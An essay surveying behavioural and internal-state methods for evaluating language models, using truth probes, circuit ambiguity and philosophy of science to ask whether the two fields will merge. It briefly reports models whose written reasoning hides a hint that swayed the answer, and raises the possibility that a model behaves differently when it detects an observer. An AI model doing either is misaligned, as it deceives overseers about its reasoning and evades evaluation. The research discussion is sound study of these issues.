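# Whether behavioural and internal-state evaluation of AI systems will become one science

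## The two ways of measuring an AI system and what it would mean for them to become one science

Researchers measure AI systems in two ways. In behavioural evaluation, they study only the inputs they give the system and the outputs it returns, including its answers, its actions and any text it produces about itself. In internal-state evaluation, they read or change the numbers inside the network, either its weights (values fixed by training) or its activations (values computed while processing a particular input). Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment.

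Researchers on both sides usually want to measure constructs, which are properties they cannot observe directly and must infer from evidence. Honesty, reasoning ability and a grasp of what other people believe are all constructs, and either a test score or a pattern of activations can be evidence for them. Whether the two kinds of evaluation will become one science depends largely on whether they supply evidence about the same constructs. They may, but "honesty" in a transcript and "honesty" in the middle layers of a network could also be different properties.

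### Measuring from the outside

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, defines behavioural study as the study of a model *f* through input-output pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* comes from a finite test set. Nobody can try every input, so every behavioural result rests on a sample.

The most familiar way to sample a model's behaviour is the benchmark, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe as a set of standardised questions with one correct response each. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but they become less useful as models improve. Models reached nearly full marks on the early language benchmarks SQuAD and GLUE much sooner than their designers expected, and then did the same on the harder replacements. Test questions also leak into training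 data, in which case a score may partly measure memory.

Controlled experiments borrowed from psychology test for the construct more directly. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reason that a system with property X should show behaviour Y, and a system without it should show behaviour Z. But Y may have another cause, and a system with X may still fail to show Y. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, ran into both problems. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Several language models correctly inferred that she expects chocolate, but Voudouris points out that they may have been trained on online copies of the test materials. When Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed. That failure is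 also inconclusive, because Keller and Eisenmann report later work in which many such errors disappeared once the prompt explained what transparency implies.

An experiment can also reveal differences in performance that a benchmark's average score would hide. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The experimenters had predicted such a gap because a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string.

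Questionnaires are the simplest instrument, because a language model will answer questions about its own personality or moral views. The answers shift with the wording of the prompt, so Hagendorff and colleagues advise treating them as facts about the model under a given prompt rather than about the model in general. Indirect tests can also contradict a model's direct answers. When asked outright whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 warned against stereotypes, but in a word-association task it tended to pair "Julia" with home and wedding, and "Ben" with office and salary.

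Researchers can also watch what a system does. They let models play repeated games against each other, provoke them into misbehaving (red-teaming), or look for deception and flattery in long exchanges. The behaviour they observe is closest to what users eventually encounter, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment because several things usually vary at once.

### Measuring from the inside

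A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list then passes through a stack of layers. In simplified form, each layer adds two updates to what it receives:

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at that position. The lists *h* are the activations that researchers most often read. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) looks most closely at Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each, or about 131,000 numbers per token in total. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares such access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode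 on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are not an explanation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as its grammar or whether it is true, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that property, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

A probe requires the researcher to name the property beforehand. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to remove this requirement. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, drawn from a very large set, with nearly all the weights α at zero. Researchers hope that each direction φ, or feature, has one meaning, which a person or another model can guess from the texts that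 activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

Steering and ablation test whether a part of a network influences its behaviour. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs (*h* → *h* + αφ) and records how the output changes. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but other structures may influence it too. In ablation, the researcher disables a component and checks whether any behaviour disappears. Other parts sometimes take over the disabled component's function, so an unchanged output does not prove that the component was idle. In a related technique, activation patching, the researcher records activations during one prompt and inserts them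 while the model processes another.

Barez and colleagues call work "mechanistic" only if it examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to support causal claims. By this definition, a probe on its own counts as internal-state evaluation but not as mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions.

### One statement, measured twice

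Take the sentence "The city of Paris is in France", and let the construct be whether a given model takes it to be true.

The behavioural way to measure a model is to ask it a yes-or-no question and record the answer. A finer version uses the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, gave models six worked examples, asked whether a statement was true or false, and recorded the probability of each answer word. If "true" had a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This still measures the model's output, although someone using a chat window would see only the word.

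For the internal measurement, Poulis and colleagues took 1,594 sentences about cities, half of them true, and set 478 aside for testing. They ran the rest through the model, recorded the activations *h* at the final full stop, and subtracted the average μ. Then they fitted a list of weights *w* so that

*p*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

came out near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list *w* is the "truth direction" at that layer. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

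The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but the high scores in the early layers came from some surface property that happened to go with truth in the training sentences. When the same researchers applied probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", AUROC fell to about 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every pair of true and false sentences the wrong way round. Probes trained on plain sentences also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

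Two further details complicate any comparison of the answer with the probe. First, both teams scored their measurements against the facts of geography, but the construct is what the model takes to be true, which can be wrong. When a model has learned a false statement as true, a good measure of the construct should register it as true, so accuracy alone cannot validate the measure. Second, getting an answer requires asking a question, but researchers have commonly trained truth probes on bare statements. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence yielded a truth direction almost at right angles to the one from the sentence alone. A researcher who compares a model's "yes" with a probe trained on bare sentences is therefore comparing the model in two different conditions.

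Even a probe that generalises needs a baseline, since the text may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes reading each score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores here are *R*², the fraction of variation in the target that a prediction captures. In a test on small networks with known ground truth, the raw probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less to find and not because the network represented the target less well. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg also revisited four well-known claims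 from probing, one of them about truth, and reports that some hold up against a floor computed from the text, while the text largely explains others. For the Paris sentence, a natural floor would be a classifier given only the words, with no language model.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr gave the example of a cash register, where the order of the items must not affect the total, whatever procedure the machine uses and whatever it is made of.

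Ku and colleagues apply the levels to language models, and the methods described above can be arranged on their scheme.

| Method | Level it mainly informs | What it could establish about the Paris sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Computational | How often the model answers such questions correctly |
| Observed conduct | Computational | Whether a model that plans a trip treats Paris as a French city |
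| Questionnaire | Computational | Whether the model reports being sure |
| Controlled experiment | Computational and algorithmic | Whether negation or rewording changes the answer, and so by what route the model reaches it |
| Probe | Implementation, with a bearing on the algorithm | At which layer true and false sentences separate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Implementation, with a bearing on the algorithm | Which features are active as the model processes the sentence |
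| Steering | Implementation | Whether adding a truth direction turns "no" into "yes" |
| Ablation | Implementation | Which components the correct answer depends on |

Other work assigns these methods to levels differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates behaviour with the computational level alone and assigns information processing to the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann assign internal methods to both the implementation and the algorithmic level. The term "physical parts" is also ambiguous here. For Ku and colleagues, the parts are a network's units and weights, which are software. The chips that run the network are well understood, and almost nobody in this debate is interested in them.

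These schemes disagree about the middle level, which is where the two kinds of evaluation are most useful to each other. Psychologists have long inferred the shape of mental representations from judgements of similarity. When researchers asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 how alike pairs of tones or colours were, the replies yielded a helix for musical pitch and a colour wheel. Other researchers have found circular arrangements in the activations of networks processing cyclical data. Both are claims about the form in which a model represents something, and in principle researchers could check them against each other in a single model. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks already blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because the procedure is written down only in the weights.

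### Where the two communities came from

Researchers have studied the internals of neural networks for almost as long as the networks have existed. Barez and colleagues begin their history in the 1980s, when Hinton showed that networks can learn units that stand for recognisable features of a concept. In 1991 Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 image researchers produced pictures of what each layer of a vision network detects, and between 2016 and 2019 computational linguists trained many probes to find grammar in activations. The vision and language groups often treated their work as separate. In 2020 Olah and colleagues set out a programme to explain networks as circuits of understandable parts, and the label "mechanistic interpretability" then brought many of these researchers together. By mid-2024 researchers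 had scaled sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. AI safety motivates much of the recent work.

Behavioural evaluation comes partly from machine learning, where benchmarks were used to rank and improve systems, and partly from the behavioural sciences. In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues argued for studying AI systems as ethologists study animals, an approach they called "machine behaviour". *Machine Psychology* first appeared as a preprint in 2023, when language models had become capable enough to take psychological tests in words, and its 2024 version describes such tests as already widespread. A related group at Cambridge, for which Voudouris writes, treats AI systems as a new kingdom of species and has built a virtual laboratory in which artificial agents attempt tasks designed for animals and young children.

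The two communities were never completely separate. In the late 2010s, linguists ran behavioural tests of grammar on the same family of models that they probed. Since then, limited access has helped keep the groups apart. Companies do not release the weights of many leading systems, so outsiders can study only their behaviour, and Hagendorff and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach works on closed models. This boundary comes more from commerce than from the subject matter, and a change in access could shift it.

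### Four possible outcomes

Unification would mean that both methods measure the same constructs and that one theory predicts the results of both. A theory of how networks store facts might predict both which false statements about cities a model will accept and what its activations will look like when it accepts them. Evidence of unification would be a published theory whose predictions researchers have tested against both behaviour and internal states, with a failure in either test counting against it. Calls for such a theory are weaker evidence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists integration with cognitive science as a future direction and expresses the hope that shared principles will connect scattered findings, which suggests that they do not yet.

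In a linked division of labour, the two fields stay distinct but constrain each other through linking hypotheses. A linking hypothesis is an explicit, testable claim that a given internal state goes with a given behaviour. One such hypothesis might be that whenever the probe at a certain layer scores a sentence above 0.5, the model will call the sentence true, however the question is worded. The sign of this arrangement is that interpretability researchers withdraw or narrow claims because of behavioural results, and behavioural researchers reinterpret tests because of findings about the activations. Barez and colleagues describe roughly this relation, in which behavioural tests help validate internal findings and odd behaviour prompts internal investigation.

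Either field could absorb the other. The absorbed field would survive as an auxiliary technique, with no research questions of its own. Internal-state research already depends on behavioural tests to some extent. In one line of work, researchers count a circuit as identified if it reproduces the model's performance on a set of test questions. If researchers came to study circuits only to explain test scores, behavioural evaluation would have absorbed that work. If internal-state evaluation absorbed behavioural evaluation instead, behavioural tests would survive only as a quick preliminary to the internal examination that decides the result. The observable sign in either case would be that the absorbed field's constructs disappear from the literature while its instruments remain.

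The last possibility is separate programmes, in which the two fields use different constructs and neither corrects the other. The sign of this would be that the two fields report opposite results about "honesty" in the same model and nobody feels obliged to resolve the contradiction. Voudouris leans towards this possibility when presenting cognitive evaluation as a contrast to mechanistic interpretability. Poulis and colleagues examined truth directions without analysing the model's answers, and left the relation between the two to future work. No single study can cover everything, so an omission like theirs is a sign of separate programmes only if it becomes standard practice in a field.

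The outcome may differ between constructs. For example, researchers might link the truth of simple statements to activations but still measure personality with questionnaires.

People who speak of two fields "coming together" may mean different things. They may mean that the fields' findings agree. Haller and colleagues obtained high scores on plain true-or-false statements from both answer probabilities and probes, but that result doesn't require a common theory, and both measures could be tracking how familiar a sentence is. They may mean that the fields share a theory, which can happen without a merger. Physics and chemistry, for example, share quantum mechanics but keep separate departments. Or they may mean that institutions merge, which can also happen on its own. A company may put behavioural testers and interpretability researchers in one team and publish their results together without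 either group's findings changing what the other believes about the model.

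## Philosophical arguments for and against a single science

Philosophers and psychologists, writing mostly about human minds, have argued against the idea that good enough tests could reveal how a system works, and against the idea that a complete record of its internals would explain its behaviour. The first idea, if true of AI systems, would mean that nobody needs to look inside them, and the second would make tests little more than a convenience. Philosophers and psychologists have also disagreed about whether sciences that study the same thing at different levels should ever merge.

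### Behaviour does not fix mechanism

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass without thinking. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so an enormous team could in principle write down every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible. The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the search with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of a matching conversation.

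Block's argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.
2. The lookup machine has this capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent, because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which must depend partly on how a system produces its replies.

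To support the third step, Block imagines a man called Jones who learns from a comic book how to play two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method.

Block claims only that at least one kind of internal process disqualifies a system from counting as intelligent. He also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our academic journals and turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite unlike ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. On this view, finding that an AI system relies on a stored list would overturn a high test score, but finding an unfamiliar process would not.

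An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the calculation himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the list needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

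This answer works for Block's purpose but makes the argument less useful against evaluators. Someone who tests a language model for reasoning can treat its outputs as evidence of reasoning without defining reasoning as a pattern of outputs, and that evidence can be good even though an impossible machine would produce the same outputs. One could also amend the definition so that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. Block replies that this gives up the behavioural position because it sets a condition on the internal process. He is right, but the condition requires very little knowledge of the model's internals. A limit on a model's size is a fact about its inside, and it rules out the giant list without anyone having to examine activations.

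*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes the last step of his argument instead. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but says this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. On this view, Block's case gives no reason to think that internal processes matter to the concept of intelligence.

Psychologists faced a more realistic version of this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not settle the question, because a claim about a representation yields no predictions until the theorist also specifies the processes that operate on it. Two theories with different representations can therefore predict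 the same behaviour if their processes make up for the difference.

Take someone who has memorised a chess position. One theorist supposes that she stores an array of dots and scans it to see whether the knight attacks the king. Another supposes that she stores a list of statements about the pieces and derives the answer from them. If she takes longer when the pieces are far apart, this seems to favour scanning, but the second theorist can postulate a derivation that needs more steps for greater distances. More generally, let *P* be a process that works on one kind of representation, and let *T* translate that kind into another without losing information. Then the process

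*P*′ = *T* ∘ *P* ∘ *T*⁻¹

If a process *P* operates on the first kind of representation, then a process that translates the second kind back into the first, applies *P*, and translates the result forward again does for the second kind what *P* did for the first. Anderson concluded that wide classes of representations can yield identical predictions about behaviour.

*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) objects that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions and lists five fallacies in the argument. Anderson replied in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). One weakness of the argument is that *P*′ in the formula does more work than *P*, so a theorist who cares about economy will prefer *P*. Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, for example between one code for all information and separate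 codes for pictures and words.

Anderson also made an exception for "decisive physiological data", which psychologists in 1978 had little prospect of obtaining. Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every activation. If those data are decisive, Anderson's result gives these researchers a fairly direct argument for combining behavioural and internal measurements.

### Whether better tests can help

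Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, applies the same reasoning to current AI, by analogy with psychology's turn away from behaviourism. Different computational mechanisms could produce the same output on a benchmark, and an evaluator who sees only the output cannot tell which one did. Some mechanisms break a problem into parts and solve it, some retrieve a similar problem from the training data, and some exploit a cue in the wording. Whether the system reasons depends on which mechanism it used. Konigsberg infers that no evaluation limited to inputs and outputs can justify saying that a system reasons, and that better benchmarks cannot remove this limitation.

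His own evidence counts against the last part. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems, such as, in Konigsberg's example, a remark about fifteen books on a shelf in a question about the price of apples. The correct answers stayed the same, but the scores of GPT-3.5 and other contemporary models fell substantially, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg takes this as a sign of memorisation and says that the researchers had to leave the behavioural framework to find it. But they changed the inputs and recorded the outputs, which is behavioural evaluation by his own definition. Later in the paper he asks for benchmarks that can tell mechanisms apart, which would be better than existing ones. He suggests mixing problems with familiar structure and new content, on which a system that reasons should do better, with problems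 with new structure and familiar content, on which a system that memorises should do better.

The notation makes the problem look worse than it is, because *M*(*o*) depends on a single output and evaluators collect many. If *M*(*x*, *o*) is the set of mechanisms that turn input *x* into output *o*, then after *n* tests the surviving mechanisms are

*M*(*x*₁, *o*₁) ∩ *M*(*x*₂, *o*₂) ∩ … ∩ *M*(*xₙ*, *oₙ*)

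and each further test either shrinks this set or leaves it as it was.

Suppose a system correctly adds every pair of two-digit numbers. It may have memorised the answers, since there are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs. For ten-digit numbers there are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Even if a network with eight billion weights stored one answer in each weight, it would cover only about one pair in ten billion, so a handful of randomly chosen sums would expose it. If the system answers them all correctly, testers can rule out a memorised table using only one internal fact, the size of the network.

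The tests would not show how the system adds. It might work from right to left and carry digits, or it might estimate the total and correct the last digits separately. If both procedures always give the right sum, no input will distinguish them by their answers. Psychologists can sometimes distinguish such procedures by timing people, but timing is less informative for a standard language model, which does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. Konigsberg is right about mechanisms that compute the same function. But his examples mostly concern reasoning, memorising and exploiting shortcuts, which compute different functions that happen to agree on the original benchmark.

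Perturbation tests are also limited, because researchers must assume something about how each mechanism would fail before they can decide which ones a falling score excludes. Konigsberg assumes that anyone who understands arithmetic will ignore the fifteen books on the shelf. But a solver who has learned that school problems rarely include useless numbers might try to use them and still be reasoning, though badly.

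Asking the model to show its working does not solve the problem either, because, as Konigsberg points out, the displayed reasoning is another output. When Turpin and colleagues included a hint in the prompt that a particular option was correct, the hint influenced the model's answer, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

Konigsberg would keep behavioural tests, but he also wants theories that derive different behavioural predictions from different internal processes, and direct evidence about those processes. This is a programme for unification, one of the four possible outcomes.

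### Internal findings do not interpret themselves

The opposite argument starts with what a researcher can learn by examining a system's internals. She may find that certain activations accompany certain inputs, or that disabling a component changes the output. To say what the component is for, she also needs a description of what the system is doing. If several descriptions fit the same measurements, she can't use those measurements to choose between them.

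In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation let them record the state of every transistor and disable transistors one at a time to check whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to the other two. These transistors were not specific to that game, because each transistor in a general-purpose chip performs a small logical operation that many programs can use. Researchers who found a similar result in a brain might nevertheless conclude that the region was specialised for the game.

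One can reply that the experimenters chose the wrong behaviours. A video game uses nearly all of a processor's functions, so "starts Donkey Kong" is a very crude description of what the processor does. If they had tested elementary instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a value to memory, the effects of the damage would probably have been easier to interpret. This reply defends the method of disabling parts, but it concedes that the method works only if someone has already divided the behaviour into sensible pieces.

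The microprocessor study concerned methods that failed to find the right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out one explanation even when researchers can search exhaustively. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could, for example, compute "A or B" and "not both" and then combine them, or compute "A without B" and "B without A" and check whether either holds. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so explanations that attribute different methods to the network conflict.

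Interpretability researchers have two main strategies for finding such explanations. In the first, they look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units. They measure how well the circuit does by

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which circuit and network agree)

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in their XOR network and found 85 with zero error. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each unit in these circuits. A unit's activations can often be divided into "0" and "1" at more than one point, and each division may yield a different gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

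In the second strategy, researchers begin with an algorithm and look for units whose activations correspond to its intermediate steps. To check a match, they change one of those steps in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

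Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped being significant beyond four gates.

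Combining this evidence with more behavioural tests would not have solved the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from some added noise, the researchers already knew everything the network did. A stricter standard for internal explanations might help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every low-level state and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out.

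One reply to the problem of rival explanations is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions. If an explanation lets researchers predict and control a network, a rival that does so equally well may not be a problem. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to stop a model from producing a harmful output, but much less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model reasons or remembers, since the rival explanations may differ on that point.

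The networks in the study were also far smaller than any language model and performed far simpler tasks. Méloux and colleagues grant this but put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale. They point to a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model performs a vast range of tasks with the same weights, which may constrain explanations more tightly, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to check.

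### Belief, acceptance and the electric fish

Even if researchers firmly established a single circuit, they would still have to decide which psychological term applies to it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, examine research that tries to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. The usual procedure is to list the features of a belief and look for an internal state that has them. Herrmann and Levinstein's list requires that the states be mostly true, fit together, occur across different topics and help to produce the model's output. Researchers who find a truth direction often think they have found a candidate for such a state.

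Friedman and Duede object that a different state could pass too. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. Friedman and Duede's argument has four steps:

1. Acceptances can guide what a system does, fit together and turn up across many subjects, so they may meet much the same criteria as beliefs.
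2. Philosophers tell the two apart by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant between contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake.
3. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false gives no information about how the state would respond to new evidence or different stakes.
4. So a successful probe does not show that a model believes anything, and researchers must observe the model across contexts to find out.

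The third step is the one open to dispute, because researchers can change the stakes and apply a probe at the same time. They could record the model's activations for "The bridge is safe" in a casual conversation, in a prompt where a convoy is about to cross, and after the model has read an inspection report. Friedman and Duede do not rule this out, since they criticise existing techniques and describe designing a suitable dataset as a research task in itself. The experiment would still need behavioural data. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions shift with the wording of a prompt, so a change in the probe's reading might come from the wording rather than the stakes. That explanation would be less plausible if the model's decisions changed along with the reading.

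Probe results also depend on the concepts researchers choose. In networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth may track what experts widely believe, because the two nearly always coincide in the training sentences.

Friedman and Duede's discussion of intention shows how one internal finding can support two readings. The philosopher Williams examined features that were active while a model composed a rhyming couplet. Even when the model had settled on "hat" as the final word, "cat" continued to influence what it wrote. Williams took this as evidence that the model lacked the firm commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a fallback and let it shape how they carry out their original plan. They do not claim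 to know which reading is right, only that nobody can decide by studying the features in isolation.

They turn to neuroscience for a positive model. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer and colleagues argued that their field had become preoccupied with circuits. One of their examples was the weakly electric fish, which locates objects in the dark by generating an electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal so that they don't jam each other. Scientists mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunting that signals on that scale mostly came from other fish communicating, while prey produced signals that affected a small area. They then applied small-area signals and discovered a filtering mechanism. Their earlier recordings were correct, but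 without knowing how the fish live, they had no reason to apply the stimulus that would trigger the mechanism.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice of stimulus when they select prompts on which to record activations. Friedman and Duede suggest varying four things: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools the model can use and the earlier conversation it can see. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on moral and political questions and offered them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

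The cutlery experiment is useful for anyone deploying a model, but it doesn't settle the question about belief. Friedman and Duede say that its results can be stated without attributing any beliefs to the models. If behavioural researchers generally stated their results that way, they would drop the construct that interpretability researchers are trying to locate, and the two groups would probably pursue separate programmes. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge another weakness of evidence from behaviour across contexts, which is that a model might behave differently when it detects an observer. In that case more behavioural tests could produce more of the same misleading evidence, and an internal measurement would be especially valuable.

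Friedman and Duede expect interpretability to produce important results. They differ on this point from Cappelen and Dever, who hold that its findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states in a model. But Friedman and Duede claim that these findings are not "the whole or even the largest part of the story". They favour dividing the work so that behavioural research comes first and supplies the hypotheses that interpretability researchers then test.

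### How sciences at different levels relate

Philosophers of science have asked whether a mature science of parts eventually replaces the science of the whole. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam thought it might. They arranged the objects of science in six levels: social groups, multicellular organisms, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. They proposed that the science of each level would in time reduce to the science of the level below. In their sense, one theory reduces to another if the second explains every observation the first explains and is at least as well systematised. They offered this proposal as an empirical hypothesis, supported by past successes in explaining wholes by their parts.

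Applied to AI, their view makes behavioural evaluation the science of the whole and internal-state evaluation the science of the parts. It most naturally predicts that the second will absorb the first, because the lower theory has to explain the same observations but doesn't have to keep the higher theory's concepts. If a theory of circuits predicted every answer a model gives, researchers might still run behavioural tests to check it but stop using words like "honesty". The two sciences would be unified only if those words survived as names for states that were also part of the circuit theory. The microprocessor study suggests that complete access to the parts does not automatically produce such a theory, but it can't refute a prediction about the long run.

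Jerry Fodor made the opposite bet in *Special Sciences* (1974), whose subtitle substitutes "disunity" for Oppenheim and Putnam's "unity". His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, and money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but these events have nothing interesting in common physically. In general, suppose a higher-level science has a law

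*S*₁ → *S*₂

which says that events of kind *S*₁ bring about events of kind *S*₂. To reduce it in the strict sense that Fodor had in mind, we need a physical kind that goes with *S*₁, another that goes with *S*₂, and a physical law connecting the two. If *S*₁ can take many forms, the best we can write is

*S*₁ ↔ *P*₁ or *P*₂ or *P*₃ or …

Fodor denied that an open-ended list like this is a kind that figures in laws. The higher-level science therefore keeps its own concepts and generalisations, even though everything it describes is physical.

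Block's Martians illustrate the same possibility for intelligence. In language models, "takes the sentence to be true" might correspond to different patterns of activations in different models, and to several patterns within a single model depending on how the user phrases the question. Behavioural researchers could still discover laws about which false statements models accept, but no single internal state would correspond to acceptance. On this view, behavioural and internal-state evaluation would be separate programmes, connected only where behavioural laws have exceptions. Fodor thought that lower-level sciences explain the exceptions to higher-level laws, so interpretability researchers might explain why a model that usually follows a behavioural regularity departs from it on a particular prompt.

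The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that multiple forms do not rule out reduction, because each kind of structure can have its own reduction. Human pain might reduce to one kind of state and Martian pain to another. Separate reductions are often enough for an evaluator. A company that wants to know whether its model is lying needs a linking hypothesis that holds for that model, and may not need it to hold for anyone else's. But the next version of the model may require a new hypothesis. If researchers had to start again with every release, they would have a collection of local results and little general science. How far Fodor's argument applies therefore depends partly on how much the internal states of different models resemble each other, which is an empirical question.

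In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver rejected the autonomy that Fodor defended, but they did not call for eliminating psychology. They considered functional explanations, which account for a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities or internal states. For example, someone might explain how a model answers a yes-or-no question about which country Paris is in by saying that it retrieves the city's country, compares this with the country in the question, and then answers. For this explanation to be true, parts of the model must do the retrieving and comparing. The functional explanation is therefore already partly a claim about the mechanism, though it leaves out what the parts are and how they are organised. Piccinini and Craver called such explanations mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations when the missing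 details are filled in.

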